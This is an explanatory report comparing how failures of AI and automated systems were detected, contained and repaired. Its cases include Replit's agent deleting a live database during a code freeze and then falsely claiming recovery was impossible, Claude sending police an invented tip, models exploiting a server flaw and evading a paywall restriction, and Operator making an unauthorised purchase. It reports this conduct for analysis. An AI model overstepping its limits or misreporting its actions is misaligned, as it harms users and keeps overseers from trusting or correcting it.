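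Taking Tay offline contained the harm but did not repair the system. Two days after the launch, Microsoft was still working on the vulnerability and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Rempe suggests that limits on posting rate and an alarm for abnormal behaviour would have helped. These could have worked without a person, but they too would only have contained the harm. A limit of 500 posts an hour, for example, would have restricted Tay to 12,000 posts a day without making them any less offensive.

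An organisation may also withdraw a failed system permanently instead of repairing it. Rempe describes how Amazon scrapped an internal recruitment tool in 2018 because it had learned from ten years of CVs to rank women lower. Those CVs reflected past hiring that favoured men, and nobody had poisoned them.

### A deleted database and a false report that it was gone

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the live database. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

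Replit had built the rollback function, but Lemkin decided to use it, so this was a manual repair. An agent working alone might never have tried the rollback, because its output had ruled out that option.

No corrupted data or misleading input is known to have caused the deletion. The misleading statement came from the system, and could have kept its user from recovering the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent either had made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Listing the available backups in the prompt would help if the agent lacked information, but if it made up answers, a separate program would need to check its claims against the database.

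Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes including automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that he also pointed to backups that users could restore with one click, and promised a refund and an investigation. The technical measures limit the damage an agent can do when it doesn't follow instructions, but don't make it more likely to follow them, so they are closer to containment prepared in advance than to a repair of the cause.

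They also protect only Replit's customers. A few days after reading about Lemkin's database, the engineer Vanlightly saw a report that another agent, Google's Gemini CLI, had deleted a user's files.

### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The tip claimed that its writer had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

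Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. It is not clear whether software or a person applied the spam label, but the label contained the failure before anyone knew that an AI model was involved. It may also have helped hide the failure, because no detective followed up the tip and complained.

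Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the company's first contact with the police to 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Anthropic therefore took at least nine more days to notify the police, which it attributes to a technical review. The police called the overall delay unacceptable.

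Nobody had fed the model false material in this case either. But the tip was misleading input for the police, and a person reading it would have had little reason to suspect that a language model was involved.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats the tip as one of four kinds of unintended action. Others included exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic contained the problem by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also trying to repair the problem by changing its training, though it acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough.

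Anthropic tested new monitoring software on every case in the report, and the software blocked them all. Blocking known cases is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the developers already knew about these ones, so the result is weak evidence that the software would catch a new kind of mistake.

### A repair that did not last

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had already tried to fix the failure that led to its freeway pause in November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June listing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed construction zones. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) puts the recall at nearly 3,800 vehicles. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

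On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day.

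Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department found cars had kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that those on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. An outsider could not judge between these descriptions without knowing how many closures the cars had handled correctly.

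When the conditions that cause a failure are uncommon, a period without incidents after a repair may not mean the repair worked. Suppose a fleet meets 40 freeway closures a month and wrongly enters one in 100. Even if the repair changed nothing, the chance of a month with no incidents is 0.99^40, or about 67%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 100, the cars would have to handle about 300 closures in a row correctly, which would take seven and a half months.

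This case shows how a system can lose one function while keeping others. It did not involve poisoned data or false statements, since the cones and patrol cars were real. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports freeway service in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. The service might therefore still meet a required minimum, but it had not returned to its previous state.

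The Department of Motor Vehicles also took the decision about recovery away from the company. According to Potter, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. Microsoft and Replit, by contrast, set their own conditions for recovery.

### When a false answer disappears

The case of DuckDuckGo's AI summary is a closer match to misinformation. The summary repeated claims planted on Reddit that Donald Trump had died, and later returned to normal. This could have happened in at least two ways, which would look the same to a user. An employee might have blocked the Reddit posts, which would be a manual patch. Or accurate pages might have replaced the posts in the search results, so that the same software produced a correct answer without anyone at the company intervening. The second would be autonomous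 recovery in a weak sense, since it would depend on other people publishing better pages.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a refund policy that contradicted the airline's official terms, and Rempe reports that the customer won in court in 2024. Nobody had planted the false policy, and the airline already had the correct one to check against. The ruling held the airline responsible for the mistake but did not itself correct the chatbot.

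### Detection, containment and repair compared

The table treats Waymo's two freeway pauses separately, because the first ended in a repair that failed.

| Case | Corrupted data or misleading input? | What contained the failure | Response aimed at the cause | Did the failure return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes | Microsoft took the bot offline | Work on an undisclosed vulnerability | Too early to tell when Microsoft reported |
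| Replit's agent | None known | Lemkin restored the database | Mostly limits on future damage | Not known |
| Philadelphia tip | None known | A spam label | Changes to training | Too early to tell |
| Waymo, May | No | Waymo paused freeway rides | Recall | Yes, by November |
| Waymo, November | No | State ban and company pause | Waymo must show an effective fix | Freeway rides still paused in mid-November |
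| DuckDuckGo's summary | Yes | Not known | Not known | Not known |

In every case where the repairer is known, people chose the repair. The only containment that may have been automatic was the spam label, which was not part of the system that failed.

How quickly failures were detected seems to have depended more on who could see the output than on how serious it was. Thousands of people could read Tay's posts, and other drivers could film a Waymo car, but the false tip went into one website's records. As with the tip, few people are likely to see a poisoned model's errors.

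In two of these cases, faster detection software would have saved little time because most of the delay came after the failure was noticed. Lemkin knew at once that restoring the data mattered, but was falsely told that it was impossible. The failure on Route 101 was visible from the start, but the ban came six days after the incursion.

### Why these cases cannot give a recovery rate

A failure that a system repairs by itself in two seconds rarely becomes news. Suppose a company's systems fail 10,000 times in a year and repair 9,000 of those failures unaided. Staff fix the other 1,000, and newspapers report ten of those failures. A reader would see ten failures, all repaired by people, and might conclude that the systems never recover by themselves, although they did so 90% of the time. The same ten stories could appear if the systems had repaired only 100 of the 10,000 failures, or 1%.

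Silent failures that go unreported bias the evidence from case reports in the other direction. Duan and colleagues could measure self-correction in agents only because they examined complete records of both successful and unsuccessful tasks.

Who the user is also affects which failures become public. Rabanser and colleagues mention a *Washington Post* columnist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought some for $31.43 without permission. They also cite a New York City chatbot that gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Unlike most users, the columnist, the journalists and Lemkin all had an audience.

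Companies that search for failures and publish them will look worse than companies that do neither. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight group Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. Case reports are more useful for judging how severe a failure can be than how common it is. Rabanser and colleagues note that safety engineers assess severity and frequency separately.

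### The records an evaluator needs

Incident databases can leave out the recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. Anyone using such entries to count recoveries would miss this one. An entry should remain open until someone has recorded how the incident ended.

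Internal logs are better, as long as the search covers all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records that missed an incident from January 2026. The company found the incident only after discovering more records in August.

An evaluator needs a log of when each failure began, when someone or something first detected it, and when the harm stopped. Replit's case shows why the log should also include repairs that the system wrongly ruled out, and Waymo's shows why it should include the times when the system worked. For DuckDuckGo's summary, the most useful records would be the pages the search returned before and after the correction, and a list of any changes employees made in between.
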